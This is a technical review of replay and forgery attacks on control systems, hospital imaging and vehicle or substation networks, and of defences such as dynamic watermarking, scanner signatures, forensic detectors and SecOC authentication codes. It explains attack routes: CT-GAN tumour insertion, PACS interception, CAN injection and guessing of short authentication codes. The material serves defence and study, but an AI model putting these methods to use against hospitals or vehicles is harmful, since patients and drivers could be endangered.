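For a linear plant, Liu and colleagues give formulas for the loss of control quality caused by the watermark and the rise in squared residuals under replay. Both are proportional to the watermark's variance, so halving the variance halves both. The designer can still choose how to distribute the watermark across the actuators. The best choice concentrates it in one fixed combination of actuators, the one that shows up most clearly in the sensors for a given loss of control quality.

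Another design leaves the commands unchanged. Each sensor passes its readings through a filter with secret settings that change over time, and the receiver applies the inverse filter. This distorts a recording made under old settings, but live readings are recovered intact and control quality doesn't suffer. Both ends need the same settings at the same time, however, and an attacker who captures the sensor also gets the settings, as with a shared key.

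*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2026) reduces the disturbance caused by the watermark by adjusting its strength during operation. The system, which first appeared in 2025, is designed for machine tools. It estimates the probability that a replay is under way, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the watermark's strength from this estimate and the latest measurement. The training penalises large watermarks and deviations from the undisturbed path, and it rewards probability estimates close to 0 or 1.

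In one test on a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, the attacker replayed old position readings and reversed the sign of every command. In all 40 runs, the detector raised its first alarm one step after the replay began, and on average the belief passed 0.95 within 15 steps. A strong fixed watermark also gave quick detection but disturbed normal operation more. Detection was slower and less reliable with a simple rule that made the watermark proportional to the belief. Before an attack the belief is close to zero, so this rule makes the watermark too weak to produce the evidence that would raise the belief.

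There is a sharp trade-off between detecting the attack quickly and keeping the machine on its path. A policy trained only to increase the detector's confidence triggered the first alarm immediately, but it pushed the machine about 100 times as far off its path as the full policy did. A policy trained only to save energy disturbed the machine least, but it took 34 steps on average to trigger an alarm.

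Aftabi and colleagues also ran the system on a real stepper motor, with control electronics like those in 3D printers. They trained the policy on a software copy of the motor and transferred it to the real one. When the attacker replayed the position readings, the belief reached 1 within five samples. This is evidence that the method works despite real delays and timing jitter, although a single motor is much simpler than a whole machine tool.

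### A robot arm beside a person

The abstract for Sinopoli's talk on the original work at CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compared a replay to intruders who record and play back security video. In the robot experiment, the replayed data is actual video. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, simulated a UR5, a common six-jointed industrial arm, that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. A neural network steers the robot. Thirty times a second, the network receives a 160-by-120-pixel image with colour and depth, along with readings from the robot's joints, and outputs a movement command in three directions.

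The attacker can see and replace the images but not the joint readings, and cannot observe the watermark. To create a replay, the researchers started two runs from matching states and, after two seconds, began feeding the images from one run to the controller of the other. Because the starting states matched, the switch caused little or no jump in the picture. The robot then avoided the human arm's recorded position, while the real arm was somewhere else.

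No simple equation predicts how 19,200 pixels will change when the arm moves. The researchers therefore trained an encoder, a network that compresses each image into 64 numbers, and a second network that predicts the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the watermarked command. They trained both networks only on clean runs. The detector predicts four images ahead, which takes 0.13 s, and compares its predictions with the encoded versions of the images that arrive. It then rescales the differences, called residuals, using their average and spread in clean runs.

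A cumulative-sum detector adds each new set of rescaled residuals to a running total, shrinks the total slightly towards zero, and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large. Errors in random directions largely cancel, while errors in a consistent direction build up. The detector works less well against replay than against a constant bias, because a replayed watermark makes the residuals more variable without pushing them in one direction.

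The detections that Parameshwaran and colleagues report come from a different calculation, which updates a belief that a replay is under way, as DynaMark does. The belief starts at 1 per cent. For each group of four images, the detector calculates how likely the residuals are in normal operation and how likely they are under a replay, given the watermark's strength. If they are ten times as likely under a replay, Bayes' rule raises the belief from 1 to 9 per cent, and two more such groups raise it to 50 and then 91 per cent. The actual rise is slower because the formula allows for uncertainty about when the attack began. The cumulative sum cancels out of this formula, so it does not affect the reported detections.

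As in DynaMark, a learned policy sets the strength of the watermark. Its training included an extra penalty whenever the robot came too close to the human arm.

With the watermark, the belief first crossed the alarm level after the replay began in 29 of 30 attacked runs. The median delay was 1.23 s, or about 37 images. In the remaining run, it crossed the level both before and after the replay began. Without the watermark, it did not cross the level in any of the 30 attacked runs or 30 clean runs.

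The zero for unwatermarked runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation guarantees it if the researchers gave the detector the true watermark strength. At zero strength, the formula does not distinguish normal operation from replay, so the belief stays at 1 per cent whatever the images show. A fairer comparison would use the cumulative-sum alarm on unwatermarked runs, but the paper gives no figures for this.

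A simpler defence may also work. The joint readings are trustworthy in this experiment, and they determine where the robot's arm should appear in the picture. Once the real arm and the recorded one have moved apart, a program that compared the arm's expected position with its position in the picture should detect the replay without a watermark. The watermark would then matter mainly in the first moments, before the positions differ, or when the camera can't see the arm. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-off analysis in replay attack detection with safe and suspicious sensor measurements*, study systems in which an attacker can modify some sensors but not others, and use both kinds of sensor together with a watermark.

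False alarms are the more practical problem. The belief crossed the alarm level in six of 30 clean runs with the watermark, or 20 per cent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 39 per cent. At 20 per cent, a robot that makes one reach a minute would raise 12 false alarms an hour, which few factories would tolerate. One possible cause is that training rewards the policy for a confident belief whether or not it is correct.

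### Stopping without the camera

An alarm does little for a person next to the robot unless the robot reacts to it. Parameshwaran and colleagues added a supervisor based on the Simplex design, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one becomes unreliable. When the belief stays above 0.9 for a set number of updates, the supervisor disconnects the vision controller and its watermark. The replacement controller uses only the joint sensors and performs a damped stop, reducing the hand's speed by a fixed proportion at every step. If it removed a tenth each time, for example, about 4 per cent of the speed would remain after one second.

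In a separate test of 30 attacked runs, the results were:

| Measure | Without the stop | With the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Minimum clearance | 2.3 cm | 12.2 cm |
| Clearance at the end | 7.4 cm | 21.0 cm |
| Average speed at the end | 0.140 m/s | 0.003 m/s |

This is a large improvement despite the detection delay, which mattered little partly because the robot was slow. At 0.14 m/s it travels 17 cm in 1.23 s, but at 1 m/s it would travel more than a metre. The simulation also left out the sensing and actuation delays of real equipment, and the researchers have not yet studied what happens if the person keeps moving after the robot stops.

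Two of the 30 stops came before the attack, which began only two seconds into each run. A needless stop is usually safer than a collision, but a stationary arm can still be in a moving person's way. Frequent stops would also tempt operators to switch the supervisor off.

### Bounds for nonlinear machines

The variance calculation for the robot treats the response to a small watermark as approximately linear. Chen and colleagues avoid that approximation by bounding the response instead of computing its distribution. They use incremental gains, which bound how far two outputs of the same system can differ when its inputs differ by a given amount. Their method maximises a lower bound on how strongly a mismatch between the old and new watermarks affects the detector's score. It also keeps an upper bound on the watermark's disturbance to the plant below a chosen limit, and can adjust the controller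 and the state estimator at the same time.

If the lowest score a replay can produce is above the highest score normal noise can produce, a threshold between the two gives no false alarms and no missed replays. This guarantee is stronger than a high detection rate, but it holds only if the noise stays within known limits and the command affects the measured output immediately. In many machines the command changes a speed first and a position later, so the lower bound on a replay's score is zero unless the engineers add a direct channel from the command to the output.

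The watermark doesn't have to be Gaussian noise, but it must not repeat. If it had a period of one hour, an attacker who replayed readings exactly one hour old would supply the correct response. Chen and colleagues tried two signals on a simulated robot with a single link. One came from a chaotic system, which follows fixed equations but never settles into a cycle. The other switched at random between a positive and a negative value every 0.1 s. Without a watermark, the detector's score stayed below its threshold throughout the replay. With one, 1,000 simulated runs of each design gave these results, where "loss limit" is the bound on the disturbance to the plant:

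| Watermark | Loss limit | Replays detected (original design) | Replays detected (optimised) | Average delay (original design) | Average delay (optimised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 4 | 100% | 100% | 3.79 s | 1.92 s |
| Random switching | 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.22 s | 0.66 s |
| Chaotic | 1 | 87.4% | 97.3% | 10.28 s | 8.34 s |
| Random switching | 1 | 69.5% | 99.6% | 13.15 s | 6.01 s |

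The optimised design was better in every case, most clearly when the plant could tolerate only a small disturbance. But a six-second average delay would be far too long for a robot working next to a person, though it might be adequate for a water tank. Random switching also seems the safer of the two signals for secrecy, because anyone who learns a chaotic system's equations and current state can predict its signal, at least for a while.

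### Attackers who can reproduce the response

The test fails if the attacker can work out how the plant should respond to the current watermark. In the memoryless example, an attacker who reads the command $u+\varphi$ can send back that value plus simulated noise of variance 1. The residual then has variance 1, as in normal operation. The attacker doesn't need to separate the watermark from the command, so the whole watermarked command has to stay secret.

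This requirement may not hold for the attacks in the literature. Both Aftabi and colleagues and Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can change commands on their way to the plant, and anyone who can change a command can usually read it. The watermark catches these attackers because they replay old data without using what they could read. Encrypting the commands would hide the watermark from an attacker on the network, but not from malware inside the controller, such as Stuxnet.

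In a plant with memory, the attacker also needs a model of how the plant behaves. In *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán and colleagues distinguish a "cyber" adversary, who eavesdrops but does not try to learn the system model, from a "cyber-physical" one, who also infers the model. They show that Mo and Sinopoli's detector catches only the first. They later proposed a detector that uses several watermarks, and then one that divides the work between local and remote controllers.

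An attacker who alters live readings instead of replacing them may not need a model. If the attacker subtracts half a metre from every tank reading, the reported level still rises and falls with each watermarked command. After the first reading the residuals look normal again, just as they did without a watermark.

Faking the robot's camera images is harder than faking a tank level, because the attacker would have to produce 30 images a second that show the arm responding to each new command. But the detector compares only the 64 numbers that the encoder extracts from each image. An attacker who had a copy of the encoder and could read the commands might need to make only small changes to recorded images to produce the right numbers. Parameshwaran and colleagues did not test such an attacker, since they assume that the watermark stays hidden.

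## Altered scans between a hospital scanner and the diagnosis

A medical scan is easier to fake than a robot's camera feed, because the fake does not have to keep responding to new commands. A false scan can also mislead both a radiologist and a diagnostic model, since they usually work from the same file. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) intercepted a computed tomography (CT) scan on a working hospital network. Separately, they used a neural network to add or remove tumours in CT scans of the lungs, and measured how often the altered scans deceived radiologists and a screening model.

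### The route from scanner to radiologist

A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles, and a computer combines them into a stack of cross-sections called slices. The scanner's workstation sends the slices to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS) using DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images. The PACS server stores the scan, and the radiologist's workstation retrieves it, sometimes within minutes. Some hospitals also run a web server so that doctors can view scans from elsewhere.

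An attacker can alter the scan on any of these links, on the PACS server, or in the memory of the viewing program. An attacker on the scanner's link or in the server can reach every scan, while one on a single workstation can reach only the scans opened there.

With the hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues took a man-in-the-middle position between a CT scanner and the PACS, then scanned a medical dummy. The scan crossed the network twice, once unencrypted to an internal web viewing service and once to the PACS server over TLS 1.2. TLS 1.2 normally encrypts data, but the researchers could read the second copy too. Because TLS 1.2 has settings that authenticate messages without encrypting them, this doesn't prove that an alteration to that copy would have gone unnoticed. The supplier of the PACS software, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt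 this traffic because "it is not common practice".

The test showed that someone in that position could read the scans. According to the paper's abstract, the researchers also manipulated scans on the network, but the detailed account covers only interception. The scans the radiologists later judged came from a public collection.

### Adding and removing tumours

A lung scan can contain more than 157 million points, far too many for the generative networks of 2019 to produce at once. CT-GAN therefore changes only a small cube of tissue. It blanks out the cube's centre, and a network called a generator fills the gap to match the surrounding anatomy. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the filled cubes from real ones, and the generator improves until the two are hard to tell apart. Mirsky and colleagues trained one generator on large nodules, which are often cancerous, and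 another on harmless spots less than 3 mm across. The first fills any gap with a tumour, and the second with healthy-looking tissue.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then examined 80 scans without knowing that any were false. The screening model, which had won a million-dollar competition for diagnosing lung cancer in 2017, examined the same scans. Counted by patient, the results were:

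| Scans | Outcome counted | Radiologists (three readings per scan) | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with tumours added | Cancer diagnosed | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with tumours removed | Cancer missed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
| 10 genuine, healthy | Correct | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 genuine, with cancer | Correct | 29 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

So additions deceived the radiologists 99 per cent of the time and removals 90 per cent. The paper's text gives 95.8 per cent for removals, which is closer to the rate per tumour (the radiologists missed 174 of 183) than to the rate per patient. The text also says that the model "was fooled completely", although the model still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours CT-GAN had removed.

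These errors would have had serious consequences, because the radiologists agreed that all the added tumours needed follow-up and that one third of them needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist noticed anything odd, which was some noise near one of the tumours erased from the scans.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and asked them to find the fakes in 20 more scans, five of each kind. Additions now succeeded 70 per cent of the time and removals still succeeded 90 per cent of the time. The radiologists were right in 61 per cent of their judgements about whether a tumour was real. They were right in only 39 per cent of their judgements about removals, because they recognised just 2 of the 30 removals they assessed and wrongly suspected 5 of 23 untouched places. The numbers are small, but the difference makes sense because a radiologist who has been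 warned can examine a visible tumour more closely, but has nothing in particular to examine where one has been removed.

### Why the false image passes both checks

Mirsky and colleagues also tried a cruder method, in which a program pasted a real tumour from one patient into another patient's scan. One radiologist examined ten of these scans and ten genuine ones, and recognised all ten fakes but also called three genuine scans fake. The pasted tumours cut through airways, had visible edges and had noise that didn't match the surrounding tissue.

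Contradictions between altered and untouched data exposed the partial replays in the water networks. A generator that fills a gap in a scan to match its surroundings avoids most contradictions of this kind. The result looks plausible to a radiologist, and it also fits the statistics that a model learns from real scans, because the generator learned from the same kind of scans. A water network has other sensors whose readings may contradict a false one, but a hospital often has only one recent image of the tissue and would need a repeat scan or a biopsy to get an independent measurement. An earlier scan helps less, because a new nodule could be a real cancer that has grown since.

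*Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to generate false diseases in chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and contrasts this with adversarial noise. An attacker can add faint noise to a healthy X-ray so that a model reports disease, but a radiologist will still see a healthy chest. A visible false disease misleads both the model and the radiologist, and the attacker needs no knowledge of the model. Using a model to double-check radiologists therefore gives a hospital little protection if both receive the same altered file.

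Newer image generators have made such forgeries easier to produce. CT-GAN's makers had to train networks for one disease, but *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that general image editors can now add or remove lesions in real scans from a written instruction. Its collection of edited images covers 19 diseases and abnormalities.

People are not much better at spotting the results. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises a test of entirely artificial X-rays. In the study, published in *Radiology*, 17 radiologists looked at 264 images, half of them fake. Only 41 per cent suspected anything before the researchers mentioned fakes. Afterwards, their average accuracy in telling real images from fake ones was about 75 per cent, with individual scores from 58 to 92 per cent. Experience did not help,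 according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, and the radiologists diagnosed the conditions shown in real and fake images equally well, at about 92 per cent. An altered scan may be harder to recognise than a fully artificial one, because nearly all of it is genuine.

### What each defence covers

If neither the reader nor the model can recognise a false image reliably, the hospital has to protect the file or search it for traces of editing. The defences cover different points on the route:

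| Where the attacker alters the scan | Encrypted links | Signature made in the scanner | Forensic detector at the workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the scanner, before signing | No protection | No protection | May detect it |
| On the network | Prevents it | Detects it | May detect it |
| On the PACS server | No protection | Detects it | May detect it |
| In the viewing program, after all checks | No protection | No protection | No protection |

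The entries for encryption and signatures assume that the hospital has set them up correctly everywhere, which seems to be rare.

### Encryption in transit

Properly configured, TLS encrypts a scan in transit and reveals any change to it. DICOM has specified how to use TLS since 2000 (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020, *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*). But the protection ends at the PACS server, so an attacker there can still change the scan. Every route the scan takes also needs protection. In the hospital that Mirsky and colleagues tested, perfect encryption between scanner and archive would still have left the copy for the web viewer exposed.

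Hospitals have practical reasons for leaving encryption off. Some old scanners and databases don't support it. Encrypted connections also depend on certificates, and an expired certificate can stop medical devices from communicating during a patient's treatment. Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, accept that the benefits of encryption inside a hospital may not outweigh this risk, but they insist that unencrypted systems must never be reachable from the internet.

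In October 2025, Brüggemann and colleagues found 9,141 DICOM services on the public internet. Of these, 4.6 per cent supported TLS, and about a third of those used weak encryption settings. At least 1,780 services gave strangers access to patient records.

Some of these services were probably honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. In *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), Yaben, Elzer and colleagues tried to remove honeypots and other false results from a January 2026 scan of the internet, which cut the apparent number of exposed hosts by 39 per cent. That left 3,979 hosts that accepted connections without authentication, and none of them used encryption. The researchers notified the operators that spring, but only a few services became safer.

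An open server threatens the integrity of scans as well as privacy, because DICOM includes a command for storing files. Yaben and colleagues conclude that an attacker could add false scans or replace real ones, but for ethical reasons they sent only a harmless connection test. Neither survey shows how many hospitals encrypt traffic on networks that are closed to outsiders. Servers left open to the internet are probably among the worst maintained, so the share of encrypted links inside hospitals could be higher.

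### Signatures made at the scanner

A digital signature stays with the file, so it protects the scan on the server as well as in transit. Mirsky and colleagues consider a signature from the scanner the best way to detect their attack. If the scanner signs each image and the radiologist's viewing program checks the signature, changing even one pixel between them will make the check fail. Any diagnostic model must also check the signature before it processes the scan. The delay from signing and checking hardly matters here, unlike on a vehicle's internal network, where messages have to arrive within milliseconds.

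DICOM has included signatures since 2001. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2022a* (2022), an edition of the standard's security rules, defines an optional "creator" signature, which the device makes to show that nobody has altered the pixels since it produced the image. The current edition, NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), also defines an "authorization" signature for the technician or physician who approves the image, which shows that the pixels are the ones that person saw. If an attacker altered the scan before it reached the approver's screen, the approver would sign the false version, so this signature can't replace one from the scanner.

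In practice, hospitals hardly use either. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues had not seen signatures used in any PACS, and a year later Eichelberg and colleagues noted that most scanners could not produce them. In 2026, Brüggemann and colleagues reported that healthcare facilities still do not deploy DICOM's security features and that software often lacks them. Signing images at capture is still a recommendation. According to RSNA's press release, the X-ray researchers want scanners to automatically attach a signature linked to the technologist when they capture an image.

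Eichelberg and colleagues describe a workaround for scanners that cannot sign their own images. A small computer next to the scanner receives each image, signs it and passes it on. The scanner and its short link to the computer remain unprotected.

An attacker can also delete a signature. As long as a hospital has both signed and unsigned scans, an unsigned one raises no suspicion, so the viewing program has to know which scanners sign their images and reject unsigned images from them. A digital watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the pixels, is harder to remove, but it degrades the image, which is rarely acceptable in medicine. (It is unrelated to the physical watermark in the robot's commands.) Signatures also usually expire after a few years, and hospitals keep scans for much longer. One remedy is for an outside service to sign the scan's hash together with the date, and to renew that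 record before it expires.

Signatures alone do not prevent replay, because an attacker could send the same patient's signed scan from last year in place of today's. The viewing program can detect this if the signature covers the examination's identifier and date and the program compares both with the doctor's order.

The most serious gap in signing images is a compromised scanner, which will sign a false image with its real key. Mahler, Elovici and Shahar (2020), in *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices*, list 23 potential attacks on imaging devices and note that many devices run outdated software, partly because manufacturers have had to repeat a slow certification process after changing it. Malware in the viewing program can also change the picture on the screen after the signature check has succeeded.

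### Forensic detectors

A forensic detector searches the image for traces of editing. It needs no cryptographic keys, so a hospital can use it on unsigned scans, including old ones intended for model training. It might also catch changes made inside a scanner, though an attacker there could perhaps alter the raw X-ray measurements before the computer reconstructs the slices, which might leave fewer traces.

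Tools for detecting tampering in ordinary photographs work poorly on medical scans. Mirsky and colleagues tried a method that looks for breaks in a camera's characteristic noise. It did not work on their altered scans without adaptation, because reconstructing a CT image changes the noise. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) also calls existing forensic methods inadequate for medical images. Researchers have since built larger medical test collections, such as *CTForensics* (2026), which has 75,990 images and covers ten generators.

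The variety of generators matters because a detector tends to learn the traces of the ones in its training data, and a hospital can't know which one an attacker will use. In *HexMIL*, Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on lung scans altered by one generator and tested it on scans altered by others. The detector divides every slice into small overlapping patches and learns how much weight to give each patch, then each slice. This suits the problem because the altered tissue fills only a tiny part of the scan. The weights also show which parts of the scan the detector relied on, and the most heavily weighted point lay inside the altered region about 71 per cent of the time.

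Pontorno and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen altered scan higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Their detector averaged 92.0 per cent on generators absent from its training data, against 82.9 per cent for the best earlier method. It did worst, at 84 to 86 per cent, when trained only on CT-GAN's alterations.

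This is a clear improvement, but a detector with an AUC of 92 per cent could still miss many altered scans or raise many false alarms in a hospital. If the scores of genuine and altered scans both followed bell curves of the same width, it would catch about 76 per cent of altered scans at a false alarm rate of 10 per cent, but only about 37 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. A hospital that makes 200 CT scans a day would get about 20 false alarms a day at the higher rate and two at the lower. Real performance could be worse, because all the test scans came from one public collection of lung images. Pontorno and colleagues have not yet tested the detector on scans from other hospitals, other parts of the body or MRI machines.

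Removed tumours may still be harder to detect than added ones. An earlier detector looks for tissue that a generative model cannot reconstruct well. Pontorno and colleagues note that it works for added tumours but less well for removed ones, because the filled area closely resembles healthy tissue. The radiologists in the CT-GAN study also had difficulty detecting removals.

Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Mangaokar and colleagues found that detectors trained on real and fake images caught Jekyll's forgeries very reliably, but the researchers then modified Jekyll so that it evaded them. An attacker with a copy of the hospital's detector could do the same, and the hospital would then have to retrain the detector on forgeries it may never have identified.

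## Authenticated messages on vehicle buses and industrial networks

A hospital scanner can take a second to sign an image, and the signature can be long, but vehicle buses and industrial networks have tighter limits. A car's brake controller may receive 50 wheel-speed messages a second, each with room for only eight bytes, and a protective relay in a substation has a few milliseconds to disconnect a faulty power line. Engineers have added authentication codes and counters to both kinds of network, but they had to shorten the codes in cars and give up digital signatures for the fastest substation messages.

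### An open bus

The Controller Area Network (CAN), which Bosch developed in the 1980s, links a car's electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that run the brakes, engine, locks and other functions. Every message reaches every ECU on the bus. It contains an identifier for the type of message, up to eight bytes of data and a checksum against transmission errors, but nothing that proves who sent it. As Althunayyan, Javed and Rana (2025) explain in *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network*, any ECU can send messages under another's identifier, and anyone with access to the bus can record and replay messages. They describe how thieves stole a Toyota RAV4 by reaching the CAN wiring near the front bumper and injecting messages that unlocked the doors and started the engine.

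When an attacker replays messages on a shared bus, the live messages still arrive. If the attacker replays wheel speeds of 50 km/h while the car is standing still, the brake controller receives both 50 and 0, and twice as many messages as usual, which a simple detector could flag. To replace the live readings, the attacker has to silence the genuine sender or get between it and the rest of the bus. The replayed messages then arrive at the normal rate, so the receiver needs another way to detect that they are old.

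### One message, step by step

AUTOSAR, a consortium of vehicle makers and suppliers, publishes a scheme for authenticating messages called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). The sender and its receivers share a secret key, and each keeps a counter for every type of message. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024) sets out how they use the key and counters.

Suppose an ECU is about to send wheel-speed message number 1,001. It joins together a 16-bit identifier, the speed and the full counter value, and computes a 128-bit authentication code over all three. The frame is too small for all of this, so the ECU sends only the first 24 bits of the code and the last 8 bits of the counter. The last 8 bits of 1,001 represent the number 233:

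> Speed 50 km/h (4 bytes), counter 233 (1 byte), code (3 bytes)

The receiver last accepted message 1,000, so it looks for the next number that ends in the same 8 bits as the one in the new message, which is 1,001. It computes the authentication code over the identifier, the received speed and 1,001, and compares the first 24 bits with those in the message. If they match, it accepts the speed and stores 1,001 as the latest number.

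This single comparison checks origin, content and freshness. If an attacker replays the message when the receiver has reached number 1,300, the receiver again looks for the next number that ends in those 8 bits, which is now 1,513. The sender computed the old code with 1,001, so the codes don't match and the receiver rejects the message. Without the identifier, an attacker might pass off a genuine wheel-speed message as some other reading protected by the same key.

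AUTOSAR defines three standard profiles, which divide the frame differently:

| Profile | Bits of the code sent | Bits of the counter sent | Data that fits in a classic CAN frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8 | 4 bytes |
| 2 | 24 | None | 5 bytes |
| 3 | 28 | 4 | 4 bytes |

Profile 2 uses no counter, even in computing the authentication code, so a recorded message remains valid for as long as the key does. AUTOSAR permits this profile only where the ECUs have no synchronised counter.

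### Lost messages

When messages go missing, the receiver has to work out how far the counter has moved. With 8 bits, it can do this after up to 255 missing messages in a row, or about five seconds at 50 messages a second.

Profile 3 sends only four bits, typically two from the message counter and two from a second counter that changes more slowly. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* (Rosenstatter, Sandberg and Olovsson, 2019) analyses what happens when messages are lost. Two bits distinguish only the next four messages. If the authentication code doesn't match, the receiver can add four to its guess of the message counter and try again. With two retries, it recovers as long as one of the next 12 messages gets through, which at 50 messages a second means within 240 ms.

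After a longer gap, the receiver rejects genuine messages until it receives a synchronisation message with the full values of the slower counters. In Rosenstatter and colleagues' example, the wait can last 255 messages, or about five seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels some 140 metres. Manufacturers can shorten the wait by sending synchronisation messages more often, but this adds traffic to the bus.

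### Restarts and exhausted counters

An ECU loses the contents of its ordinary memory when it restarts. It could save the counter to permanent memory after every message, but this would be slow and would wear out memory that has to last at least ten years. AUTOSAR's Profile 3 therefore builds the counter from three parts. The trip counter rises when the car starts or when the managing ECU wakes up or resets. The reset counter rises at regular intervals, such as every second. The message counter rises with each message and returns to zero when either of the other two changes. Joined in that order, the three parts form one long number that only increases. The ECUs need to save only the trip counter, and a message recorded on an earlier trip is rejected because its trip counter is too low.

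A restarted ECU has the trip number but not the reset number, so it too must wait for a synchronisation message. Rosenstatter and colleagues criticised the profile because the ECU can't request one. They built an extension that allows such requests and tested it on three microcontrollers. The receiver recovered in 25 ms on average. Without the extension, and with a synchronisation message every 200 ms, it could have waited for most of that interval.

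The synchronisation message can itself be replayed, and the receiver's only protection is to reject counters lower than those it has already accepted. An ECU that can't read its saved trip counter restarts from the lowest value. An attacker could then presumably replay an old synchronisation message, followed by readings from the same trip, until the next genuine synchronisation message arrived. *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026) notes that SecOC leaves it to each implementer to make the counter survive a reboot.

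Counters can also run out. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024), which covers the software inside each ECU, warns that replays become undetectable once any part of the counter reaches its maximum. The ECUs keep communicating anyway, since losing the messages could be worse than losing their protection. A 16-bit reset counter that rose once a second would reach its maximum after 18 hours. That is long enough for most car journeys, but Rosenstatter and colleagues note that some ECUs in heavy vehicles stay active for days. A counter with the full 24 bits would last 194 days.

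Protection also depends on configuration. In the same specification, the setting that makes an ECU verify received messages is off by default. If an engineer overlooks it, the receiver removes the authentication code without checking it.

### Guessing a 24-bit code

An attacker without the key can still guess the code. A 24-bit code has $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible values, so a random guess succeeds once in that many tries on average. At 1,000 unrestricted tries a second, the first success takes about 4.7 hours on average, and the attacker has an even chance of success after 3.2 hours.

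Retries let a receiver recover from lost messages, but they also make forgery faster. With two retries, the receiver compares each forged code with three correct codes, one for each possible counter value, and the average time to a successful forgery falls to about 1.6 hours. Forging the 28-bit code in Profile 3 would take 3.1 days without retries and about 25 hours with two. According to AUTOSAR, NIST generally considers codes of at least 64 bits sufficient against guessing. Forging a 64-bit code would take about 585 million years without retries, but the code would fill the entire CAN frame.

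The damage from one successful guess depends on the message. A false wheel speed lasts only until the next genuine reading, 20 ms later, so guessing is a poor way to mislead a model that uses several seconds of data. But a thief may need only one forged command to unlock the doors.

Limiting failed attempts lengthens the attack. A receiver that expects 50 wheel-speed messages a second could check no more than 50, which would raise the average from 4.7 hours to 3.9 days without retries. But a flood of forgeries would then crowd out many genuine messages. A stricter receiver could ignore that type of message for the rest of the journey after 100 failures. The chance of a successful forgery would then be about 1 in 168,000 per journey, and at two journeys a day the attacker would need about 230 years on average. But at 1,000 tries a second, the attacker could trigger the lockout in a tenth of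 a second and leave the car without wheel-speed readings.

*Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) notes that attackers can similarly exploit warnings about forged messages to deny service. The number of "verify attempts" in SecOC doesn't help either, because it sets how many times the receiver rechecks one message, not how many bad messages it tolerates. A more practical response to repeated failures is probably to record them, stop relying on the affected reading and switch to a slower but safe driving mode.

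Longer authentication codes are harder to guess. Rosenstatter and colleagues suggest sending a 44-bit code and a 20-bit counter in a separate CAN frame. Guessing the code would then take over 500 years at 1,000 tries a second, but every reading would need two frames, and the receiver would have to hold the data until the second arrived. CAN FD, a newer version of the bus, has frames of up to 64 bytes. A 2026 design for CAN FD uses Ascon-AEAD128, a NIST standard that also encrypts the data. Its 128-bit code and 128-bit nonce would take up half of the largest frame if the sender transmitted both in full.

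### Four milliseconds to open a breaker

In a substation, a protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and orders a circuit breaker to open when it detects a fault. Under IEC 61850, the international standard for substation networks, the measurements travel as "sampled values" and the order to the breaker as a GOOSE (Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event) message. *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025) points out that neither has authentication or encryption in its standard form. False messages of either kind can therefore operate a breaker.

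For distance protection, a common method of detecting line faults, the trip message must arrive within 4 ms, according to *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026). GOOSE meets this limit partly by leaving out the usual internet protocols, but any device on the same part of the network can replay or forge messages.

The companion security standard, IEC 62351-6, recommended RSA digital signatures in its 2007 edition. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026) explains that this failed because checking one signature took several milliseconds, while the time limit for protection messages is 3 ms and a new sampled value arrives every 0.25 ms. If a check took 3 ms, 12 more measurements would arrive before it finished, and the relay would fall further behind with each one.

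The 2020 edition therefore recommends message authentication codes with shared keys, which need much less computation. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025) describes how a sender ends a GOOSE message with a number that identifies the key, an initialisation vector that makes each code unique, and the code itself. The receiver recomputes the code and compares it with the one received.

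To detect replays, the receiver also has to check the timestamp and the two counters already in each GOOSE message, one for state changes and one for retransmissions.

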